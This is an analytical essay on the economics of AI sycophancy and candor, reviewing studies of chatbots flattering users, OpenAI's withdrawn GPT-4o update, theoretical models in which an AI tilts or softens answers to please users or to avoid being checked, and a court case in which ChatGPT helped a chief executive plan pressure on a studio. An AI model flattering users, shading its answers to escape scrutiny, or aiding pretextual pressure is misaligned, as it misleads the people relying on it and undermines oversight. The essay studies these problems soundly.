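An off-switch costs the developer nothing if A values candor slightly, because A has no reason to use it, and it raises revenue if A dislikes candor at all. A developer interested only in revenue would therefore include one, and candor would reach people who are indifferent to it but not people who dislike it. The developer would earn even more by charging for candor. It could sell A a version without candor for 20 and B the full version for 22, earning 42. Adams and Yellen called this pattern mixed bundling.

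A developer that cares about candor for its own sake can still make it compulsory. In this example, it would earn 6 a month less than with an off-switch. Avoiding candor is worth only 3 to A, but the developer charges a single price, so it has to lower the price by 3 for both users. The loss depends on the share of users who are like A. With nine users like B and one like A, the developer can keep candor compulsory, charge 22, lose A and earn 198, compared with 200 from an off-switch at a price of 20. With nine users like A and one like B, compulsory candor earns 170 and the off-switch still earns 200.

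Competition makes it harder to keep people like A. If a rival sells the same functions without the criticism, the candid developer must charge A at least 3 less than the rival does. The discount can be smaller if the candid model is better in other ways, and extra functions worth 3 to A would offset A's dislike of the criticism entirely. MacAskill and Davidson guess that users would find some pushback annoying but not switch products, which is in effect a guess that the candid model's advantage is usually large enough.

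Even where bundling works, it covers only getting the advice and paying for it, the first two steps of demand for candor. User A may still skim past the criticism or stop asking the model about anything sensitive.

### Advice tied to financial products

Most retail clients already get advice bundled with the products they buy, and the results have been poor. The seller decides what advice to include, and the brokers whom Mullainathan and colleagues audited earned their money from the funds they sold, which gave them reasons not to be candid.

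A developer earns the same subscription fee whether its model praises a plan or criticizes it, so long as the user stays. The developer therefore lacks the broker's reason to favor particular products, although advertising revenue could bring it back. But it still has a reason to please the customer, so bundled AI advice is likely to agree too much. This is harder for a client to notice than a commission because no one has to disclose it.

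Regulators have also tried separating advice from the things sold with it. Stockbrokers used to send fund managers research on companies without charging for it, and recovered the cost through trading commissions. From January 2018, European Union rules known as MiFID II made fund managers pay for research separately, either with their own money or by charging their investors through a dedicated account with a set budget. Many large managers used their own money, and spending on research fell. Britain and the European Union have since relaxed the rules to let managers combine payments for research and trading again.

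These buyers were professionals whose work depended on information, and they still bought less research once it had a visible price. That suggests many people who would accept candor as part of a package would not pay for a separate "candid adviser". But the rules also changed who paid. Commissions had come out of investors' money, so fund managers may have been taking more research than it was worth. Human analysts are also expensive, so cutting little-read research saved money, while cutting candor from an AI model would save almost nothing.

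### People who preferred the agreeable version

Whether compulsory candor is affordable depends on how many users resemble the A who would pay to avoid it. The most prominent evidence that many do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Between March and August 2025, the team first tested 11 AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several developers of freely downloadable models. The models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did.

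One of their three sets of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that answered at random would score about the same. The general advice questions are better evidence of a lean toward the user, because the researchers had not picked them for a harsh verdict. On those questions, the models endorsed the user's action 48 percent more often than people did. These rates count only answers that explicitly took a side, which the typical model did on about 29 percent of the general advice questions.

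The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either affirmed their behavior or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set either to agree or to disagree.

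In the live chats, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" than people who talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted their source more. In both the live chats and the first imagined-dispute experiment, they said they were 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions.

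People did not seem to notice the bias. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants called the agreeable and the critical chatbots objective equally often. The models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. For example, when one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model replied that the behavior, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

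However, the critical chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user had done, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. Some users had presumably behaved well, so the chatbot was not a candid adviser, and preferring an automatic supporter to an automatic critic is different from rejecting candor. The imagined disputes are a fairer test because the critical reply matched the forum's verdict. People still preferred the agreeable reply by about the same margin, but they were judging criticism of someone else's behavior while pretending it was their own.

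A neutral chatbot would have helped show how much of the gap came from liking agreement and how much from disliking condemnation. The researchers tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. Developers face the same problem, because if a model answers a question about how to carry out a plan without assessing whether the plan is wise, the user may take the answer as approval.

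### People who did not want more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more encouraging result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each person ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

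The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if the participant already leaned toward the side it supported. If participants had taken its answers at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers the two economists surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

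Talking with the ordinary chatbot instead narrowed the gap between the two sides' choices by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 among participants who decided alone. Choices moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of these the change was small enough to be chance. Participants also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version, in which 77 percent of the considerations favored the participant's side, had no detectable effect in either direction.

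Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot while allowing for its tendency to agree. A person who expects flattery can treat mild praise as a lukewarm verdict and take an objection seriously. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others, which fits this explanation, although frequent users may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, a developer that makes its model more candid may not benefit fully at first, because users accustomed to flattery would discount even deserved praise until they learned that this model praises less freely.

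The result also gives bundling some support. More than a third of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning. Nobody had asked for these, and they came mixed in with facts and encouragement. Choices converged more after conversations with a larger share of opposing points, and also after those with more facts. These are only correlations, and the study found no sign that the supportive points made the opposing ones easier to accept.

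Participants slightly disliked the extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They chose to keep the same chatbot for a later task about 65 percent of the time, and did so 1.5 percentage points less often after using the more sycophantic version, though that difference could be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to keep OpenAI's GPT-5.2 than its older GPT-4o. In the terms of the invented example, the quality of the other functions affected demand more than the chatbot's manner did, so a developer with a strong model has some freedom to choose the manner.

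To see whether the market was moving toward flattery, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading products of September 2026. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the exaggerated version. Sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024. MacAskill and Davidson feared that competition would favor flattery. So far competition does not seem to have increased flattery, but it has not eliminated it either, since every model still offered more support than opposition on average.

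### How the two results fit together

The two teams studied different situations and compared different things.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the advice | Conflicts with other people | 30 decisions, mostly economic |
| Less agreeable alternative | A reply or chatbot that said the user was wrong | An ordinary chatbot, or none |
| Effect measured | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | The decision itself, usually with money at stake |
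| Measure of preference | Stated likelihood of returning | Choice of the same or a different chatbot |
| Preference found | 13% higher for the agreeable version | 1.5 points lower for the more agreeable version |

The findings on preference are compatible, since people may like agreement up to a point and then find more of it useless or grating. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a level of agreement typical of current products to outright condemnation. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred the typical level to more extreme agreement. They suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to the amount of validation users like best. If so, a developer that made its model more candid than its rivals would lose some demand, though perhaps very little for a small change.

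Neither team tested that small change. A test would compare today's default with a model that objects more often when it has good reason to and agrees when the user is right. It would need to run for months, because users may resent a warning at first and later be grateful for it. In Schoar and Sun's experiment, financial advice that contradicted people's views earned lower ratings without clearly reducing their willingness to return, so the loss of demand could be minor.

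The subject matter may explain more of the difference than the comparison groups do. Someone deciding how much to invest has much less pride at stake than someone asking whether they mistreated a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves say that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is involved, as in politics and conflicts between groups. A prime minister's decisions often combine both kinds of question. Whether a tax cut will raise growth is a factual question, but the prime minister may already have campaigned on the cut.

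People in their experiment were also asked whether they would rather use a chatbot on the present task or save it for a later one. They chose the present task more often if it was complex or had a correct answer, and less often if it involved moral questions or guessing what other people would do. Candor that developers build into a model cannot help with questions that the user never asks it, and moral and strategic questions make up much of a leader's work.

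### The GPT-4o update

Developers who rely on users' immediate reactions can end up with a sycophantic model, as OpenAI did in 2025. On April 25, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

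Users' ratings had helped cause the problem. Developers train chatbots using reward signals, scores that determine which answers become more likely. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks weakened the main signal and undermined earlier safeguards against excessive agreement. OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off." OpenAI launched it anyway because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare different groups' reactions to different versions.

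Users approved of the new version one answer at a time, and then enough of them complained about it to get it withdrawn. Both reactions may have been sincere, since a flattering answer can be pleasant to receive and still look ridiculous next to a hundred others posted online. The people who complained may also not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up. But the episode shows that a rating given straight after an answer, which is close to what both research teams measured, can be a poor guide to what people will tolerate over time. It also shows that complaints can make a developer correct flattery that is crude enough for everyone to see. The approval that Cheng and colleagues found was phrased in neutral language and would provoke fewer complaints.

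OpenAI promised to train its models away from sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and that OpenAI would give users more ways to shape the model's behavior. These remedies can conflict, because a more candid default helps people who never change their settings, while more choice makes it easier for people who dislike candor to turn it off, as the off-switch does in the invented example.

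Making a model more critical is not technically hard. The Stanford team found that starting a model's answer with the words "wait a minute" made it more critical. The difficulty for developers is deciding how much criticism to supply and when.

### What the written rules ask for

Several developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI released a much-expanded version in February 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company wanted it to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. About two months later, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. A written rule against flattery did little good while training rewarded flattery and no one was testing for it.

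OpenAI has since built tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe list honesty, factuality, personality and style among the default behaviors the Spec covers. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic." It considers it a failure of honesty to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy or placate someone.

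Rules like these mostly govern how a model should answer the question it receives. If a minister asks how to announce a policy, a model can give truthful advice about the announcement without mentioning that the policy will fail.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes wording to fill this gap. Under the draft, a model should point out when a decision is unusually consequential and ask whether the user should be making it quickly, alone or with so little information. It should suggest options the user has left out and mention biases that anyone in the user's position might have. It should disagree openly, more readily when the stakes are high, and then help anyway if the user persists and the request is not harmful. If it raises a concern the user did not ask about, it should say that it is doing so, to keep the user from mistaking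 the concern for an answer to the question.

Forethought tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with four invented requests, three of them from people with influence over large decisions. In one, the head of an AI company says that the safety team cannot rule out that the company's newest model is deceptive. The team wants to pause development, but two competitors are rumored to be close behind. Forethought judged the answers "fairly bad" because the models mostly analyzed the competition at length and rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision. Forethought wanted the models to point out that the rumors might be false, that the executive had reasons to overrate the company's own safety culture, and that there were intermediate options, such as a 90-day pause with set conditions for resuming.

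In another request, a senator's aide asked which health bills to prioritize, based on what could pass and what would please voters. A couple of the models mentioned the benefits of a pandemic preparedness bill that did badly on both criteria, but only in passing. The third request came from an executive who was dividing computing power among teams just before a meeting, and the models again went straight into detailed recommendations. The fourth came from a product manager who was thinking of changing careers. The models gave acceptable answers but could have asked more about what the person wanted.

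This is one organization's opinion of a few answers. Forethought spent a couple of days on the exercise and calls its conclusions very tentative. It also had definite ideas about what a good answer would contain, and a reader who wanted quick advice before a meeting might have preferred what the models wrote. But the failure it describes is plausible and different from flattery. The models accepted the executives' questions as posed without telling them they were right, and people may take that acceptance as approval, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did with neutral replies.

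The draft also limits unwelcome advice from the model. The model should hold back if it expects the user to find a challenge frustrating or a new consideration preachy. This is sensible for everyday requests and would keep the annoyance tolerable for most users, but it means that a person known to dislike criticism gets less of it. The draft partly offsets this by giving the model more reason to speak up as the stakes rise and the user's view of the problem narrows. It does not settle what the model should do when the stakes are very high and the user is very impatient, which must be a common combination in a head of government's office.

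A developer could require the model to state its strongest objection once, briefly, whenever a decision would bind many people, regardless of how the user was likely to react. Few subscribers make such decisions, so this requirement would cost the developer little revenue. Most of the annoyance would fall on powerful users, who would see the objections almost every day.

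## Do expertise and high stakes make principals heed unwelcome advice?

Heads of government and chief executives may heed unwelcome advice more readily than the German brokerage clients did, because they usually know the subject better, work with advisers every day, and can lose far more from a mistake. They may also feel surer of their own judgment, which could cancel those advantages. Most studies examine only one of these differences.

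### Pension funds and their consultants

The closest equivalent in finance to a powerful principal is the board of a pension fund or university endowment. It invests on behalf of thousands of people, often employs professional staff, and pays investment consultants to recommend outside fund managers. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) cites an estimate that consultants advised on almost $25 trillion of such money worldwide in 2011.

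Pension funds seek advice far more readily than private investors do. *Choosing Pension Fund Investment Consultants* (Andonov, Bonetti and Stefanescu, 2023) found that, in a sample of 176 American public pension funds, 92 percent had a general consultant in 2001 and 96 percent in 2007. British law requires pension trustees to obtain and consider written advice from a qualified person before investing.

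Institutions also act on the advice they get. Jenkinson and colleagues studied surveys from 1999 to 2011 that covered consultants with about 90 percent of the market. When a third of the consultants began to recommend a fund, it grew on average by about 10 percent, or $0.8 billion, within a year. Funds that lost that many recommendations shrank by a similar amount. By comparison, the German clients who accepted advice carried out less than a fifth of it.

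But the advice did not make the institutions richer. The recommended funds did not clearly outperform the rest when funds were weighted by size, and they returned about 1 percent less when all funds were weighted equally. The shortfall seems to arise because the recommended funds were large, and large funds tended to do worse. These figures exclude managers' and consultants' fees, so clients' actual results were worse still. The published *Picking Winners?* (2016) describes the search for winning funds as fruitless.

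This limits what we can learn about candor from the case. The consultants' clients followed recommendations about which manager to hire, which are seldom painful to hear. A candid consultant might have told the board that neither of them could pick winning American share funds and that the board should buy an index fund. That advice would also have lost the consultant work, since Jenkinson and colleagues note that choosing between index funds takes little judgment and the managers need little monitoring. Expert clients clearly heed advice, but it is harder to say whether they would heed unwelcome advice, because their advisers had little reason to offer it.

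The institutions' own record suggests that they needed to hear it. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, examined how 3,400 pension funds and similar institutions hired and fired managers between 1994 and 2003. The institutions hired managers who had just done very well, but their returns would have been no different had they kept the managers they fired. LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* reports, from an earlier draft of the paper, that newly hired managers of American shares had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12 percent over the three years before hiring and beat them by 0.7 percent over the three years after. The auditors in Boston and New York pretended to have this same habit of chasing returns.

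Expertise may still have helped somewhat. In the same draft, institutions with large plans gained 3.2 percent over the three years after hiring, and those that used consultants to choose managers did better than those that did not. Managers of international shares also kept most of their advantage. Large plans can afford better staff, but they may also get better terms or access to better managers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the client's expertise.

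### Advice as protection

Pension boards sometimes follow advice they do not believe. *Institutional investor expectations, manager performance, and fund flows* (Jones and Martinez, 2017) compares what institutional investors expected of fund managers with where they put their money. Their allocations tracked past performance and consultants' recommendations. They tracked the investors' own expectations only marginally, according to a digest by the CFA Institute (2018), an association of investment professionals. Jones and Martinez infer that institutions base decisions on whatever they can most easily defend.

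A trustee who hires a recommended manager with a strong record can cite both facts if the manager fails, a defense not available to one who hires an obscure manager on a hunch. Andonov and colleagues found a similar motive in the choice of consultants. Large pension funds with more politicians on their boards, who have more to fear from bad headlines, hired more consultants. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the hiring. Board members elected by the plan's participants tend to know less about investing, but boards with more of them did not hire more consultants. Most funds that hired a specialist in an area such as private equity were also already investing in it.

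A leader may heed advice because it offers protection from blame rather than because it is persuasive. A minister who wants that protection will follow an AI model's advice if colleagues and voters would accept "the model recommended it" as an excuse. At present many would not, and the excuse would work best for conventional advice. A lone warning against a popular policy would not protect a minister who acted on it. But if the warning is on a record the minister cannot delete, ignoring it is harder to defend, so a minister who fears an inquiry has some reason to take it seriously.

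Personal ties also affect whom boards listen to. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) studied 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American institutions between 2002 and 2017. Managers with connections to the institution were 18 percent more likely to be hired, and strong connections raised their chances by 69 percent. Connected managers performed no better afterwards. An AI model has no personal ties to the board, which removes this source of bad choices but may also leave it with less influence than a trusted person has.

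### Seeing through flattery

Experienced leaders are used to people telling them what they want to hear, and might correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine how well this works. The AI in the model has more information than the person it advises about a relevant fact, such as the effect of a policy. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the person feels on hearing the answer, so it tilts its advice toward what the person would like to be true.

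A sophisticated person expects the AI to tilt its answers toward their political preferences and corrects for the predictable part. They still learn less than they would from a candid adviser, because the AI's answers vary less with the facts. A naive person takes the tilted answers at face value, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs.

An invented example shows how someone can recognize flattery and still be worse off because of it. Suppose a leader asks an AI model for a yes or no on each of many plans, with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A candid model answers yes when the chance is above 50 percent, and a flattering model answers yes when it is above 20 percent.

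| Adviser and leader | Chance of success the leader infers from a yes | True average chance after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Candid model | 75% | 75% |
| Pleasing model, naive leader | 75% | 60% |
| Pleasing model, sophisticated leader | 60% | 60% |

The sophisticated leader is skeptical of the adviser and so has the right belief on average, but skepticism cannot restore information that the adviser left out. After the adviser says yes, the leader cannot tell a plan with a 30 percent chance of success from one with a 90 percent chance, and will probably approve both because 60 percent is better than even. A candid model would have rejected three in eight of the plans that the pleasing model endorses.

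Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication can help a person interpret advice while making the advice worse. Suppose a model rates plans out of 10 and adds a point to please the leader. If the leader learns to subtract a point, the model must add two to have the same effect, and three once the leader subtracts two. Eventually the ratings reach the ceiling, and a mediocre plan gets the same 10 as an excellent one. A naive leader would have overrated the plans by a point but could still have told them apart.

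In Egorov and Sonin's model, people who know more about the subject receive more informative and less slanted advice, which makes expertise more valuable than suspicion of the adviser's motives. However, the financially literate participants in Boston also disliked contradiction the most. A leader who is an expert may therefore get more candid advice from an AI model but enjoy it less.

The distortion matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs diverge. A finance minister who wants a tax cut and is certain it will raise growth loses little from a flattering answer. A minister who wants the tax cut but suspects it will fail has more to lose, because the AI has an incentive to talk the minister out of a well-founded doubt. Egorov and Sonin suggest measuring the problem by varying the stated preference and the stated belief separately and seeing how the advice changes. A leader's staff could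 do this before a major decision with almost no effort.

It is unclear whether real users lose as much as the theory implies. Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a simpler model, in which people who expect sycophancy decode it completely and the amount of it makes no difference. But their experiment included no comparison with a candid chatbot, so it could not show how much more participants might have learned from one.

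### Checking only the surprises

Leaders can also have their staff check an AI model's answers, but *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that this can encourage sycophancy if people check mainly the answers that surprise them.

In their model, a company advertises how good its AI is at something like mathematics, and the user wants advice on something else, where the AI may be less reliable. The company wants the AI to look equally reliable there. An honest adviser combines the user's prior belief with the new evidence:

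estimate = prior + β × (evidence − prior),

where β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the adviser's evidence is more precise. Suppose a minister expects growth of 2 percent, and the AI's evidence points to 6 percent. With a β of 0.9, the honest estimate is 5.6 percent, and with a β of 0.5 it is 4 percent. Bold answers are therefore a sign of a good adviser, and a weak AI that wants to look strong will exaggerate, moving its answer beyond 4 percent. Cheng and Reshidi prove that this remains the company's best policy if the user checks every answer with the same probability. More checking reduces the exaggeration without eliminating it.

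The result can reverse if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often. Checks hurt a weak AI because its answers tend to be further from the truth, so the company gains by having it give some answers that attract less scrutiny. In the example, the AI might say 3 percent, which is closer to the minister's belief than its evidence justifies, to avoid a check, even though nobody has rewarded it for agreeing.

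Cheng and Reshidi note that checking in this way can be rational for someone who will be blamed for an error only if the advice led them to depart from the status quo. Much of government works under that condition, and the same defensive motive leads pension boards to hire consultants. A minister's office could counter its effect by also checking a random sample of the answers it likes. According to the model, no pattern of checking would make full honesty the company's best policy, but a more even pattern would remove the particular advantage of agreeing.

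The theory may matter less for any one leader than for users in general. A developer sets a model's manner for hundreds of millions of people, so the developer would respond to how those users check answers rather than to the habits of one cabinet office. There is also no direct evidence that developers adjust their models in response to such checking.

### Very large stakes

*Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested the common assumption that errors seen in experiments would shrink if participants had more to lose. In the study, 1,236 college students in Nairobi worked on problems that people commonly get wrong. Depending on the problem, they had to avoid an intuitive but false answer, ignore an irrelevant number when making an estimate, consider how common something is in general before judging a particular case, or reason through hypothetical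 situations.

Some students earned nothing for correct answers, some earned a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income. The students with the most at stake spent about 40 percent longer on their answers. Their performance improved slightly or not at all, depending on the task, and the errors did not come close to disappearing in any task. Experts the researchers surveyed had expected much larger improvements.

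High stakes thus made the students work harder, but often on the wrong approach. Someone who does not see that an answer is wrong can spend a long time confirming it. This makes outside advice more valuable, because an adviser can supply the missing idea. But the students had no adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether people listen better when more is at stake. Unlike the students, a prime minister can also respond to high stakes by postponing the decision, commissioning an inquiry or asking an opponent to attack the plan.

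The pension funds had very large sums at stake and still chose badly. The decisions that Goyal and colleagues studied involved over $1.1 trillion, or about $210 million each. On average, the chosen managers trailed the alternatives by 0.93 percent over three years, which is about $2 million per decision. Public pension systems accounted for all of the shortfall, while other institutions did about as well as they would have by choosing at random. This is probably partly because taxpayers and pensioners bear most of the loss when a public fund does badly, so the people choosing its managers may have only a modest stake in the result.

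A smaller experiment with real money also found that people can think well of advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. People may hold firmer views about giving than about investing, and a leader's decisions often resemble giving in this respect because they depend on values as well as facts.

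### The feeling of power

Psychologists usually measure how far advice moves people with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 100, hears an adviser say 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it in full.

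*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies of how power affects advice taking. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. Those who rated themselves more powerful took less advice. The second study found the same pattern in an estimation task. In the third and fourth, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others. Those participants also gave advice less weight, partly because they were more confident in their first answers. In the fourth study, they were also less accurate.

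*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that participants who felt powerful discounted advice from experts and novices about equally, while those with little or neutral power gave experts more weight. The paper attributes this to the powerful participants' confidence and to their feeling of competition with the adviser, as if accepting expert advice meant losing to the expert. Powerful participants who were encouraged to see the adviser as a partner did give experts more weight than novices.

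A minister who competes with a clever permanent secretary may not feel any rivalry with an AI model, and could accept a correction from it that would be humiliating from a colleague. This would help only where rivalry is the obstacle, since a confident minister may dismiss an AI model's objection just as quickly as a colleague's. If AI models come to outperform leaders in public, some leaders may also start to see them as rivals.

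De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) found that people who saw their power as a responsibility took more advice than those who saw it as an opportunity (*Whether power holders construe their power as responsibility or opportunity influences their tendency to take advice from others*). This suggests that the office matters less than how its holder thinks of it. A head of government who expects to answer to a parliament every week may take more advice than one who sees an election victory as permission to act.

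The laboratory results also need caution. Experimenters often make people feel powerful by having them write about a time when they controlled others, and psychologists have often failed to replicate findings that rely on such brief prompts. A short writing exercise is also a weak substitute for years in charge of a company. The survey by See and colleagues avoids this problem because it studied professionals with real power and coworkers, but it cannot rule out that stubborn people are more likely to get promoted. That would make little difference for predicting how leaders will treat an AI adviser, because they would tend to resist advice either way.

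### Flattered chief executives

Powerful people hear more flattery than others, which can feed the confidence that makes them discount advice. In *Set Up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied the consequences by surveying chief executives and their colleagues at American companies. They measured flattery and "opinion conformity", which is expressing agreement with the chief executive whatever one really thinks.

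Chief executives who received more of both had greater confidence in their own strategic judgment and leadership. The flattery did harm when their companies performed poorly and they most needed to hear that the strategy was failing. They were less likely to change strategy, the poor performance lasted longer, and they were more likely to lose their jobs in the end.

Surveys of this kind cannot prove that flattery caused the overconfidence, because a chief executive who punishes dissent will also attract flatterers. Flattery and overconfidence probably reinforce each other. Still, many of these chief executives had decades of experience, so the finding undermines the assumption that people who reach the top of a company must have learned to ignore praise.

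A chief executive already has sycophantic human advisers, so a sycophantic AI model could have little extra effect. A candid model could have a larger effect than it would on an ordinary user, because it might be the only adviser with no career to protect. But its advice could also be easy to dismiss, because an executive who hears one objection from a machine and agreement from eight colleagues has some reason to think the machine is wrong.

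### Executives and a share price

In 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported in *Harvard Business Review* on an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), everyone saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price a month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others discussed the question with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident than those who talked to each other, and their forecasts were less accurate.

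Unlike the German clients, who ignored advice, these executives took it, and it made their judgment worse. Peer discussion may have helped because colleagues voiced doubts, or because nobody wanted to look foolish in front of the others by predicting a huge rise. An executive alone with a chatbot has no colleagues present, and that privacy makes it easier to hold an embarrassing opinion as well as to ask an embarrassing question.

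ChatGPT's optimistic forecast may have been an error rather than flattery. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models extend recent price trends too far and give forecasts that are too optimistic, with ranges that are too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so a model with these faults would have produced a confident, optimistic forecast for any user. The executives would then have been in a similar position to the clients of the Canadian advisers who believed in their own expensive funds.

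The experiment covered one share over one month, and a single fall in price can make every optimistic forecast look bad. The models have also improved since. But the result doesn't support the idea that senior people are naturally good at judging how far to trust an AI model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who were ordinary adults, also became more confident after talking to a chatbot, but their answers to questions with a correct answer improved as well.

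### The Krafton case

The Delaware ruling against the game publisher Krafton is a rare detailed record of a chief executive receiving unwelcome advice from both a colleague and an AI model. The facts below come from Vice Chancellor Lori Will's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026).

In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also agreed to pay the sellers an earnout of $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a total of $250 million. The contract gave the studio's two founders and its chief executive operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specified causes such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

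In May 2025 the studio was preparing to release a sequel. In its base case, Krafton's finance team projected that the release would trigger a $191.8 million earnout, about twice what Krafton then thought the studio was worth. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase. He felt the company had overpaid and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover."

Kim had candid colleagues. Krafton's creative director favored releasing an early version that year, as the studio wanted. Maria Park, the head of corporate development, told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape. On June 2 she warned him that even dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would probably leave the earnout in place, while exposing Krafton to a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Some accounts, including *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* by Dhanawade,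 Favia and Stanger, attribute this warning to Krafton's legal team, but the opinion quotes a message from Park.

Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also gave him an unwelcome answer. He complained to Park that "chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out." Kim deleted the chat, so the opinion relies on this message and on his testimony at trial. The word "starts" suggests ChatGPT may have been more encouraging earlier, but nobody outside the conversation can know.

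ChatGPT then helped Kim look for a way around the obstacle. At its suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT advised Krafton to tell the public that it was protecting quality and the fans' trust, lock down the publishing rights and access to the code, and prepare material for its legal defense. It also recommended combining legal and financial pressure with incentives for moderates inside the studio.

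Krafton followed most of this. It locked the studio out of the platform the studio would have used to sell the game, and falsely told fans in a post that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the project. In late June, when talks stalled, the head of strategy suggested that a takeover might be easier. Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1 Krafton dismissed the two founders and the studio's chief executive.

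Will ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had breached the contract and that its later justifications for the dismissals were pretexts. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, gave him authority over the game's release, and extended the earnout period by the 258 days he had been out of the job. She left any damages to a second phase of the case. Krafton still faced the earnout it had tried to avoid, along with the lawsuit Park had predicted.

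### What Kim did with the advice

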